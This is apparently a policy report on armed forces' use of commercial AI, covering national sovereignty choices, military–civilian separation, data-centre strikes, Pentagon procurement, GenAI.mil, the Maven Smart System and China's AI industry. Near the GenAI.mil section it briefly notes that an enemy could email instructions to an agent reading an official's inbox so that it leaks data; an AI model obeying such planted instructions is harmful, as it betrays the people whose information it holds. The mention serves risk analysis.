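Most governments can't nationalise a frontier developer because none is based in their country. India and most European countries have to choose between foreign suppliers and weaker models of their own.

IDSA recommends that militaries work with companies, which it calls "civil–military fusion" in a general sense, not in reference to China's policy. It expects this to save militaries from spending vast sums on a project they may later abandon. But the firms it names as having the necessary resources, OpenAI, Meta, Google and X, are all American. India would therefore be relying on companies that another government can regulate, pressure or forbid to export, whereas the Pentagon would be relying on companies under its own country's laws.

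A foreign company can also withdraw service on its own initiative, as Microsoft did in Israel. Even a government that approves of that decision may worry that a US company was able to make it.

India has therefore pursued some capability of its own. The government has subsidised computing for domestic start-ups, and the Indian Navy has experimented with Samvaad.ai, a chatbot that retrieves information from large datasets. Searching documents is a sensible place to start, since a model several months or even years behind the frontier can still do it well. A weaker model would be a greater handicap if, for example, two opponents were racing to find flaws in each other's software.

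France is in a better position because it has Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 that publishes the weights of many of its models. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, software and engineers. The ministry's own AI agency manages the agreement, and the models are to run on infrastructure under French control. This gives France a supplier subject to French law and a system that no American company can switch off. However, Mistral's models have generally performed worse than the best American ones.

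Even this independence is partial. Mistral's investors include Nvidia and American venture capital firms, and it trains its models on Nvidia's chips. When the French military wanted a supercomputer for classified AI, it chose a bid from Orange, a French company, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American one. The United States could make it difficult for France to buy its next supercomputer, but disabling one that France already has would be much harder. That may be the protection France needs most in a crisis.

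Other European countries can buy from Mistral, but for Germany or Poland it is still a foreign supplier. Germany has tried another compromise. In 2025 the company that runs its armed forces' computer systems chose a version of Google's cloud that works in its own data centres, disconnected from the internet. Google can't see the data or cut off access, though the Germans will still want its updates. A country could also use a domestic or open-weight model for tasks where losing access would be disastrous, and American models for the rest. It would have to maintain two systems, but a middle-sized country could then spend its limited money on the few tasks for which independence matters.

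## The view that military and civilian AI should be kept further apart

Supporters of the first three views disagree about who should control military AI, but most want armed forces to have frontier models. People who favour more separation doubt that armed forces should have them. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) conclude in *Mind the Gap* that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial general-purpose models. Others would move military work out of commercial data centres, or have AI companies refuse it altogether. The broadest argument for separation is that other countries may feel threatened when a rival's AI companies work for its military.

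### How mistrust could grow

Suppose an American AI company sells to the Pentagon as well as to hospitals and banks. Chinese officials can't see which of its models, data centres and engineers serve the military, so they treat all of them as a possible threat. They restrict the company's products and its contacts with Chinese researchers, and they press China's AI companies to help the PLA catch up. American officials respond by restricting the Chinese companies and asking American ones to do more for the military. Both governments think they are defending themselves, but each now faces a better-armed rival and has lost trade and scientific contacts. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Cooperation on safety also suffers, because an engineer who warns a foreign colleague about a dangerous flaw may be helping a company that supplies a rival military.

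There is good evidence that governments generalise in this way. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) reports that policymakers in Washington often cite military–civil fusion to justify limits on China's access to advanced chips. They reason that if the state can call on any company to help the military, virtually all Chinese technology is dual-use.

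Some Chinese military researchers reasoned similarly about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo was a civilian system, but they saw DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). This supports the claim that rivals don't separate companies from states, and suggests that a company can arouse suspicion without doing any military work.

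In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other large companies to its list of firms that it says help China's military, and China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied", according to CNA's *China 'strongly dissatisfied' with Pentagon move against top Chinese tech firms* (2026). In November two congressional committees cited the PLA's use of Chinese commercial models, and their chairmen called for keeping such models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Some of these models are open-weight, so the PLA could have downloaded them without asking the developers. The cycle can affect those developers whether or not they want military customers.

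### How Chinese commentators see the Pentagon's AI

Zhang Jie, a Chinese financial commentator, made much the same argument about American AI that Washington makes about Chinese AI in an interview for Sputnik's *專家：美國打壓中國AI企業意在維護全球霸權* (2026) ("Expert: US suppression of Chinese AI companies aims to preserve global hegemony"). He said that nobody can clearly divide AI into military and civilian parts, and that AI companies supporting the Starlink satellite network were already gathering data for the US military. He argued that the United States knows other countries can turn civilian technology to military use because it has done so itself. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Russia has an interest in quarrels between Washington and Beijing.

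*AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, told a peace conference in Malaysia that Washington was "weaponising and militarising AI", in everyday software as well as in drones and missiles. He said China would never let any country dominate AI and would strengthen its own position, which is the response the security dilemma predicts.

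Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a longer commentary by Zhang Aoran, is much more measured. It covers Hegseth's January strategy and the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies, and describes commercial AI as becoming a lasting part of American military infrastructure. Zhang thinks the Pentagon's use of several suppliers weakens each company's power to enforce its own rules. But he treats the companies and the Pentagon as separate actors, and discusses Anthropic's dispute at length. He declines to blame AI for the deaths at an Iranian school because the public evidence is insufficient. He also says the two countries share risks, including unintended escalation and weak human control.

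Three commentators can't show what China's leaders believe, and the most careful of them fits the argument least well. Official complaints also have causes other than military ties. In July China's commerce ministry objected to threatened American sanctions over "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) presents this as a dispute over alleged theft of intellectual property. In the same statement the ministry asked for more dialogue on AI, citing a consensus between the two heads of state. It was still objecting to sanctions in October, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The two countries would probably be arguing about distillation even if no AI company had ever worked for a military.

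### Separate AI blocs

Bego expects the mistrust to spread beyond the United States and China. She warns that close ties could produce "a powerful tech-military complex" and that governments may respond by favouring domestic suppliers. Over time the world could divide into political blocs whose AI systems don't work together.

Europe provides the best evidence so far. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink to get a minerals deal. Chatham House reports that in a March 2026 poll, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington might suddenly restrict their access to critical technology. But they were worried about the American government's power over American companies, and keeping companies away from the military wouldn't remove that worry, because Washington could still give orders to a company with no Pentagon contracts.

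Bego based the study on published literature and tested it with experts. She calls its conclusions "inevitably speculative". Its recommendations are about how companies can prepare for a divided market, not about separating companies from armed forces.

### Why agreements become harder

Vaynman and Volpe offer stronger evidence about cooperation in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which compares how 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves affected arms control. Each side of an arms control agreement wants to see enough to catch the other cheating, without letting inspectors learn its own unrelated secrets. Inspectors have to look more closely when the military and civilian versions of a technology resemble each other, and a close look reveals more when a country uses the technology for many other purposes.

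| | Few uses | Many uses in the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military versions easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| Military versions hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

General-purpose AI seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons. Separation could help with one of the two difficulties. If military models ran only in military data centres, inspectors could visit those centres without seeing a bank's records. Separation would not remove the other difficulty, because companies and households would still use AI for almost everything, even if the Pentagon signed few contracts.

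Politics may explain some of the failures, and Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology determines the outcome. The United States and China both stayed out of a joint declaration on military AI in February 2026, Bego notes, although a declaration doesn't necessarily require inspections. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, places the compute for frontier AI between the easy and hard cases, because a cluster of thousands of chips is a physical object. Limits on large training runs may therefore be more practical to agree on than limits on what each military does with the models.

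### Research and lobbying

Closer ties could also make AI research less open. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, which tempts governments to control civilian research. They fear bans on publication, travel restrictions on researchers, and secrecy rules for university laboratories that accept classified funding. They also expect governments, which already restrict exports of AI chips, to place similar limits on software and algorithms.

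This is a reasonable forecast, but the paper doesn't measure how much military work has reduced openness. Companies also keep methods secret from competitors, so a decline in publishing might have little to do with the military. Military money doesn't always bring secrecy either. In the 1960s, for example, DARPA funded universities with few conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers to work with military officials on rules for weapons that use AI, so they don't recommend that researchers stay away from the military.

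Another concern is that companies will come to depend on military demand and lobby for more of it. Chatham House describes a mutual dependence that could pressure both sides to remove safeguards and rush deployment. It also finds that the military market is still too small to offset the companies' spending on AI. Anthropic, which earned a tiny part of its revenue from Pentagon contracts, was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Dependence is more likely if investors lose patience with the cost of data centres and developers need another source of money.

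Companies already appeal to national security when they lobby. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon telling the US government that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" best serve the country's security. A company can use this argument against regulation without selling anything to the military, so keeping military and civilian AI apart would only partly prevent this.

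### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a London defence think tank, though Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, counts all three as struck. Banking and payment services failed. RUSI calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. In September Amazon concluded it couldn't recover data stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

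Capacity's *Are data centres becoming targets in modern warfare* reports that Iranian state media claimed the Bahrain site was a target because of links to US military operations, and that Amazon declined to comment. An Iranian news agency also published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, where any attack would put staff at risk.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion. But RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know whether the sites it hit were doing military work. RUSI suggests Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American companies and disrupt daily life. The companies' military contracts gave Iran a justification for the attacks, but may not have been its main motive.

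The contracts also make the law of war harder to apply. An army may attack a military data centre but not a purely civilian one. It may attack one that serves both only under certain conditions, including that the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker can rarely tell which kind a data centre is, because cloud companies don't publish where their customers' work runs and can move it between sites.

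In October 2026 Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, after Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centres. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Yandex's supercomputers used Nvidia chips that Russia can't easily replace. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that the attacks appeared to be aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) describes data centres as the latest targets in both countries' campaigns against vital infrastructure.

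Separate military data centres would make it easier for a law-abiding attacker to spare civilian centres, but would do less to protect them from an attacker that wants to damage an economy. Separation could also leave a military more exposed, because a commercial cloud can move work abroad when a site is hit. Ukraine runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on a public cloud.

### Whether separation would break the cycle

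Rivalry came before integration in most of the cases Chatham House describes. Fear of falling behind China led American officials to court Silicon Valley from the 2010s. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drew European start-ups into defence, and South Korea integrated its companies with its military because of the threat from North Korea. Integration then gave rivals new reasons for suspicion, as Washington's response to China's military–civil fusion shows. Rivalry and integration evidently reinforce each other, but reducing integration would not necessarily reduce the rivalry behind it.

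Separating military and civilian AI might not end trade restrictions either. Khlaaf and colleagues note that the United States restricted Soviet access to high-performance computers in the 1970s. Such restrictions make sense whenever a rival's army could use a civilian machine, no matter who made it.

A rival would also have to believe in the separation. Patell and Guest study a related promise, that the United States would never use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The gains from breaking such a promise might exceed any penalty, and a later president might not want to keep it. In their model, a rival chooses between starting a war now, with a loss of *c*, and trusting the promise. If the promise fails, the rival suffers a larger loss, *V*. If *p* is the probability that a peaceful government turns aggressive, the rival holds back only if *p* × *V* is no more than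 *c*. For example, if domination would be five times as bad as war, a probability above 20 per cent would make war the better choice.

This is an extreme case, and Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes easier when rivals doubt that AI could give anyone so much power. But the problem of changing intentions applies to separation too. Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven years. Fudan University points out that other countries also have few ways to check how a military uses a private company's model on a classified network. Separate buildings and chips would be easier to observe than a company's policy, although a government could still secretly move a model into them.

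### Whether a general-purpose model can stay civilian

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models give an enemy more ways to attack the military systems that use them, which is a reason to separate military and civilian AI even if doing so wouldn't reassure a rival. They are also concerned that personal data in commercial training sets could help an army with surveillance and targeting. They recommend removing such data, and note that models built for a specific military task can perform it better.

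A government could act on the first concern alone by keeping commercial models out of its targeting systems. It would give up some useful abilities, but could still use the models for office work. Keeping a commercial model away from every military is much harder. The skills that help a company analyse documents or write software also help a military headquarters, and the developer of an open-weight model can't stop an army from downloading it. Keeping commercial models civilian would not have prevented the Israeli targeting systems that Khlaaf and colleagues cite as warnings, including Lavender and Gospel, because, as they acknowledge, those systems weren't general-purpose models.

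### Whether shared suppliers steady relations

Some commercial ties may make conflict less likely. A country that relies on the same systems as its enemy has a reason not to attack them, because the attacker could be harmed too. Bego gives the example of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack on Ukraine attributed to Russian proxies, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide, including to Russian organisations. She expects this restraint to weaken as countries stop sharing technology.

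NotPetya is an awkward example, since the attackers went ahead anyway. Fear of damage to its own economy probably restrains China more than Iran, which has less to lose from disrupting American cloud services. Shared suppliers also give companies a reason to oppose a break between countries. Xinhua reported China's commerce ministry as saying that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open-source models. Supporters of separating military and civilian AI can use this argument too, because rivals would find it easier to share a supplier that worked for neither military.

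## Whether commercial AI turns into military strength

An army can have access to an excellent commercial model and get little from it, because it has a lot of work to do between signing a contract and fighting better. People who want armed forces to have more commercial AI usually assume that it will make those forces stronger. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of their release, for example, makes sense only if a newer model lets soldiers do something important that they couldn't do before, as it sometimes will.

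### From a contract to a better army

Before a military headquarters can use a commercial model to help plan deliveries of fuel and ammunition, officials have to approve the model for the kind of information involved. The Pentagon sorts cloud services into "Impact Levels", and Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified information, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). If the plan is secret, the model has to run on a classified network, which has no link to the public internet. A developer can update its ordinary service overnight, but engineers have to bring each new version onto a classified network and get it approved.

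The model also needs military data. It can't track how much fuel a brigade has left unless someone connects it to the right database, which may be out of date or belong to a command that doesn't want to share it. Engineers then have to integrate the model with other software. A model in a separate chat window can suggest a delivery, but a clerk still has to type the order into the logistics system. Integration is a much larger job for weapons because it includes hardware.

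Someone has to test the result under military conditions. A model that plans well for a haulage company might fail when the roads are under fire or when an enemy plants false reports in its data. Staff need training to recognise when the model's output is unreliable. The army may also have to change its doctrine, meaning its agreed way of organising and fighting. If a model drafts a plan in ten minutes but the plan then waits two days for the usual signatures, the army gains little from the faster drafting.

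How much a military must adapt commercial AI depends on the task. Summarising a public document requires almost no adaptation, but choosing targets requires a great deal. A military can therefore adopt AI quickly in its offices without becoming much better at fighting.

### Why civilian technology is hard to obtain and use

In 2019 Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher on military technology, questioned the common belief that civilian progress in AI would make lethal autonomous weapons much easier to build. Some people used this belief to argue that a ban was urgent, and others to argue that a ban would be impractical. Verbruggen thought armed forces would find it harder to acquire and use civilian technology than either group assumed.

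She described several obstacles to getting it. Companies and defence ministries did business differently, and many companies thought the government spent too little to justify learning its procurement rules. People in the two sectors rarely knew each other. A software company's culture of innovation didn't carry over to defence, and many civilian engineers didn't want to work for the military, as Google's staff had shown over Project Maven.

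A military that overcame these obstacles would still have to adapt the technology to its own standards and develop whatever civilians had no use for. Verbruggen wrote that engineers couldn't just take a finished program and "change the names of a few variables and add a machine gun". They would need data from war, which is hard to collect and label, and war is less predictable than most settings where civilian AI is used.

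These obstacles vary between countries. Verbruggen noted that 90 per cent of technology workers in Israel are veterans because of conscription, so they already understand what soldiers need. That suggests a government can lower the obstacles, and the United States has tried to lower most of them since 2019.

### What AI companies want from a contract

The best evidence on business practices comes from Bowne, a military lawyer who studied how the Pentagon could attract commercial AI firms. He compared ordinary procurement contracts with "other transaction agreements", a looser kind of contract that Congress allows for research and prototypes.

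| | Ordinary procurement contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The Pentagon's detailed requirements | A problem for the company to solve |
| Competition | Full and open, with limited exceptions | As much as is practicable |
| Terms | Regulations dictate most of them | The two sides negotiate most of them, including rights to the technology |
| Changes during the work | Regulations restrict them | The two sides can make them often |
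| Contact during the competition | Through the contracting officer | Directly with the people who will use the product |

The difference is particularly important for AI. A ministry can describe the boots it wants in advance, but AI developers often can't tell how well a model will do a job until they have seen the data and tried it. If the first version disappoints, a contract with fixed requirements may not let them try something else.

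The looser agreements are arguably less transparent, however, and the Pentagon gives its contracting staff little training in them. Bowne cites figures showing that spending on them grew about twentyfold between 2015 and 2020, but it was still only $16 billion, compared with nearly $400 billion for ordinary contracts. The Pentagon has used them for frontier AI, including its 2025 contract with OpenAI.

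Bowne invited 370 firms in the United States whose AI might have a military use to take a survey. People at 111 firms completed it, most of them senior executives or heads of sales, and he then interviewed 15 of them. About three-quarters of the firms had a positive opinion of the Pentagon as a customer, and 8 per cent had a negative one.

Respondents were much less positive about doing business with the Pentagon. Fewer than 4 per cent agreed, even somewhat, that the barriers to entering the defence market were low. About 88 per cent agreed at least somewhat that competing for a Pentagon contract was slower and harder than for a commercial one, and 79 per cent that carrying out the work cost more. If the terms and process were the same, just over half would find the military more attractive than a commercial buyer. Only one respondent clearly agreed that the commercial market should copy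 the Pentagon's contracting practices.

Bowne concluded that the Pentagon should use other transaction agreements more often because they fit how companies develop AI. His findings support this for the firms he surveyed, but he warns against generalising from them. The sample wasn't random, and firms that disliked the military may have ignored an invitation from one of its employees. A quarter of the firms got at least 70 per cent of their revenue from the Pentagon. About 84 per cent counted as small businesses, which, unlike Google, can't afford a department of procurement lawyers. The answers also seem to date from around 2020, well before ChatGPT was released.

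Easier procurement couldn't solve the later dispute with Anthropic, which was about what the military may do with a model. A flexible contract lets the two sides negotiate those uses, but they may still disagree.

### The other obstacles since 2019

Social ties have become closer, at least among senior people. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including people from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI. The Pentagon's Emil Michael is a former Uber executive. OpenAI's engineers can also work alongside military commands, which probably helps developers understand soldiers' problems more than these senior ties do. More than two-thirds of the firms in Bowne's survey said contact with the people who would use their product was extremely important.

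The Pentagon's and the companies' cultures of innovation have also become more alike, mostly because the Pentagon has changed. A software company can release an imperfect product and fix it after customers complain. Hegseth has accepted some of this approach by ruling that delay is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. The approach is sensible for a tool that drafts memos, because someone can correct a bad memo, but less suitable for a weapon, whose first mistake may kill someone.

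Engineers' resistance seems to have become a weaker obstacle. In Bowne's survey, 65 per cent of respondents said their firm was at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using its product for lethal purposes, and 11 per cent said it wasn't. Respondents answered for their companies, so the engineers may have felt differently. At Google, resignations in 2026 didn't stop the company from supplying AI for classified work. Anthropic caused the Pentagon much more trouble than individual engineers did, because its management set the limits and the military was already using its models.

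General-purpose models have also changed the problem of adapting civilian technology. Verbruggen was writing about programs built for particular jobs, which would need new data and a lot of engineering before they could be used for military ones. A frontier model can summarise an intelligence report without first being trained for military work. Her argument remains much stronger for autonomous weapons, where the military still has to supply the data and the testing.

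Overall, the United States has made commercial AI much easier to obtain than it was in 2019. Using it has proved harder.

### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. More than three million people are eligible to use it. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, but never added Claude because of its dispute with Anthropic.

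Graham reported that the site had more than two million users in one week, which would be about two-thirds of those eligible if each person counted once. A weekly count includes both people who ask a single question and people who work with a model all day, so it is a poor measure of the benefit.

All three models have approval for Impact Level 5, so staff can give them sensitive information but not classified information. OpenAI's version has chats, files, projects and customised assistants, and the Pentagon expects people to use it mainly for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration. It can help with repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms, according to Vincent. Classified work takes place on other systems, with different suppliers and security rules.

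Even this relatively easy use of AI took time to expand. When the site opened, officials said the other companies' models would follow soon, but the next ones arrived almost nine months later. OpenAI and xAI had signed their prototype contracts by July 2025, more than a year before their models appeared on the site. A commercial customer could have started using ChatGPT the day it signed up.

Two officials who use GenAI.mil described it anonymously to Vincent in September 2026. One was enthusiastic and had told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn a new skill. That may be good training, but it also means that some people use AI because their boss insists, which raises the number of users whether or not the work improves.

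The other official warned against overselling the military's progress. The official pays for Claude at home and said that work that would take four hours on government systems could be done there in 20 minutes. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's limits: it had no API, the interface that lets other software use a model directly, and the official couldn't build agents with it or have it work inside an email inbox.

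The twelvefold difference is one official's estimate, and nobody knows which tasks the official had in mind. Government computers may be slow for reasons unrelated to AI. Other staff may have had more tools, since a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents in July.

Still, the official's explanation is convincing because it doesn't depend on Claude being a better model, and the leading models are too similar for quality alone to explain a gap that large. More likely, a model saves hours when it can search files, read messages and carry out several steps by itself, and much less time when a person has to copy everything in and out of a chat window. If so, the Pentagon would gain more from connecting the models it has to its files and messages than from getting the next ones a month sooner.

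Security makes that difficult. An agent that can read an official's inbox can also leak its contents, and an enemy could send an email with instructions for the agent. Businesses face the same danger, but the Pentagon has more determined enemies and more to lose. Some of the gap between home and office therefore comes from the need to keep information safe, although the official evidently expected the Pentagon to close much of it.

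Even large savings in office work would make an army stronger only indirectly. A mechanic who spends less time on forms can repair more aircraft, which matters in a war, but the army gains no strength if headquarters staff use the saved time to write longer reports.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven, is much closer to the fighting. It combines data from satellites, drones and other sources on one screen. Staff use it to find possible targets, check them and pass them to a unit that can attack. The Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for it in May 2024, and NATO bought a version in 2025.

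There is some public evidence that it works. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that machine learning had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. A study that year by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology looked at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used the system in exercises. The corps thought about 20 people could match a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

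If that is right, it is a large military gain, since a headquarters with 20 people is easier to move, supply and hide. But it is the corps's own estimate, and AI can't account for the whole difference, because computers, communications and weapons all improved over those two decades. The corps also spent years repeating the exercises with engineers from Palantir and other companies, changing the software and its own methods as it went, and few other units have had so much practice.

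Maven was less impressive at recognising objects at the time. Bloomberg reported that it correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for people in the corps. Moore also said that software for recommending weapons and the order of attack often did worse than people. The figures are more than two years old and the software has probably improved since, but they support Verbruggen's point that performance in one setting may not carry over to another.

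One targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve 80 targets an hour with the system, compared with 30 without it. He would then have 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The extra speed is an advantage if the system has done most of the checking and the army has enough weapons to hit 80 targets. Otherwise it may only lead to faster mistakes, or to more targets than the army can attack.

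Less is public about what frontier models add. The South Korean news site iNews24, drawing on the BBC, reported that Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System and helped sort and analyse information. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in Iran, which could mean proposing targets or only summarising intelligence about places analysts had already chosen. The Pentagon hasn't published how many of the targets Claude helped to find, how many were wrong, or how long the work would have taken without it.

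There is fairly good evidence that software like Maven can make a headquarters faster. The Pentagon also values frontier language models enough to use them in a war, but the evidence that they make a headquarters more effective is much weaker.

### Replacing Claude

When the Pentagon removed Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its two limits on their use, it unintentionally tested how easily a frontier developer can be replaced. Switching models takes work, even though most of them take text and return text. Instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with ChatGPT, and the new model will make different mistakes. Engineers have to rewrite the instructions and repeat the tests, officials have to approve the new model for each classified network, and users have to learn when to distrust it.

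The Pentagon planned to finish replacing Claude by the end of August 2026, six months after Hegseth's ban. In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Michael estimated that 90 per cent of the work had moved and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

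*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 90 per cent as a share of the classified AI workload, which could mean users, requests or computer systems. If it means requests, a few heavily used programs might account for most of them, while dozens of smaller programs still depended on Claude. The last 10 per cent could then take as much effort as the rest.

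According to the Korean outlet iNews24, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. iNews24 also says this happened about two months later than planned, because Claude was part of several systems. Two months after the planned date, the end of August, would be the end of October, several weeks after the BBC's report. Either the figure is approximate or some use continued after the Pentagon said it had ended.

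On either reading, the Pentagon replaced its only frontier model for classified work in seven or eight months, some of them during a war with Iran. That is very fast for a military, which usually takes years to replace a missile or an aircraft. But the Pentagon was lucky that three other companies had comparable models and were willing to sell them. The switch might have taken far longer if Anthropic had been well ahead of its competitors.

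The Pentagon also kept Palantir's software throughout. Maven's data connections, maps and procedures stayed in place while the model changed, which probably explains why that work switched models early. Palantir may now be harder to replace than any frontier developer, because the armed forces have built so much of their work around its system. Hegseth's rule on standard interfaces should make replacing it easier, but nobody has tested the rule by removing Palantir.

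Michael said the change had "been great", but the Pentagon hasn't published what it cost or whether the replacements made more errors. If he is right, the Pentagon lost little by giving up Claude. That would ease concerns about its dependence on suppliers, but it would also imply that having one leading model instead of another makes little difference to military strength. A country with somewhat worse models could then benefit more from AI than its rivals if it were quicker to connect the models to its data and train its forces to use them.

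## Whether China's military has better access to commercial AI

An army may gain more from easy access to good models than from having the very best one. The PLA seems to have freer access to China's best models than the Pentagon has to America's, largely because most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. Many people in Washington think it is instead because Chinese companies can't refuse to help the PLA. The Chinese models are somewhat worse, however. Since 2023, they have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

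### Who builds AI in China

Companies build China's most capable models, as they do in the United States. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six of the most notable developers. Two of them, Alibaba, which runs online shops and a cloud service, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, can pay for AI from their other businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) began as start-ups. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government are developing the country's best models. CSET has published much of the public research on the AI that the PLA buys.

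State-owned groups still build most of the PLA's radars, missiles, ships and aircraft. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that the main electronics group, CETC, has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also does military research, as do the seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence" for their close ties to the armed forces. The Pentagon has counterparts to these organisations, such as Lockheed Martin and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, but the American government doesn't own its main defence contractors.

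The Communist Party has influence inside private companies too. A company with at least three Party members is supposed to have a Party cell. In 2021 a state-backed firm took a 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. The Party can also intervene more forcefully. In 2020 regulators stopped a huge share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, less than two weeks after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them.

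More recently, officials have pushed AI developers to use Chinese chips. When DeepSeek turned to Huawei's chips, it reportedly encountered unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limited software, according to USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026). The Party can evidently get companies to act against their commercial interests, but this may make their models worse, including for the PLA, which also uses them.

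### Where the money comes from

Stanford HAI's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the difference, as Stanford HAI acknowledges, because the Chinese government also invests through "guidance funds", which put public money into favoured industries.

DeepSeek's recent fundraising shows how private and state money mix. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), according to The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). The investors had to invest through a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which suggests he wanted their capital without giving up control. In October the company raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that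 the investors included leading Chinese technology investors and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. That round was larger than the AI Index's total for China in 2025.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* already describes DeepSeek as "partially state-owned". A state shareholder gives the government another way to influence the company, but probably a minor one, given what regulators did to Ant without owning it.

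In an October 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho estimate that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese companies earn this revenue from consumer apps, access to their models, projects for businesses and governments, licence fees, and, indirectly, cloud services and advertising. Chinese customers pay for AI that generates video, but Asia Society finds that they pay little for text models and general assistants, so a growing share of the developers' revenue comes from abroad.

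Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but a Chinese start-up with little revenue might welcome a military contract. But a Chinese developer that depends on foreign customers has a good reason to avoid working for the PLA, or at least to keep quiet about it.

Chinese developers' low revenue also limits the AI the PLA can get, because training better models takes money. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

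### The power to compel and the room to refuse

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of leading developers | Mostly private, with some state shareholders | Private |
| Outside funding | Private investors, technology companies and state funds | Mostly private investors and technology companies |
| AI revenue | Small, with a growing share from abroad | About ten times as much at two companies as at China's leading six |
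| Legal power to compel | Intelligence and mobilisation laws, with the Party above the courts | The Defense Production Act and other laws, which companies can contest in court |
| Room to refuse the military | No developer has tested it in public | Real, but the government may punish a refusal |

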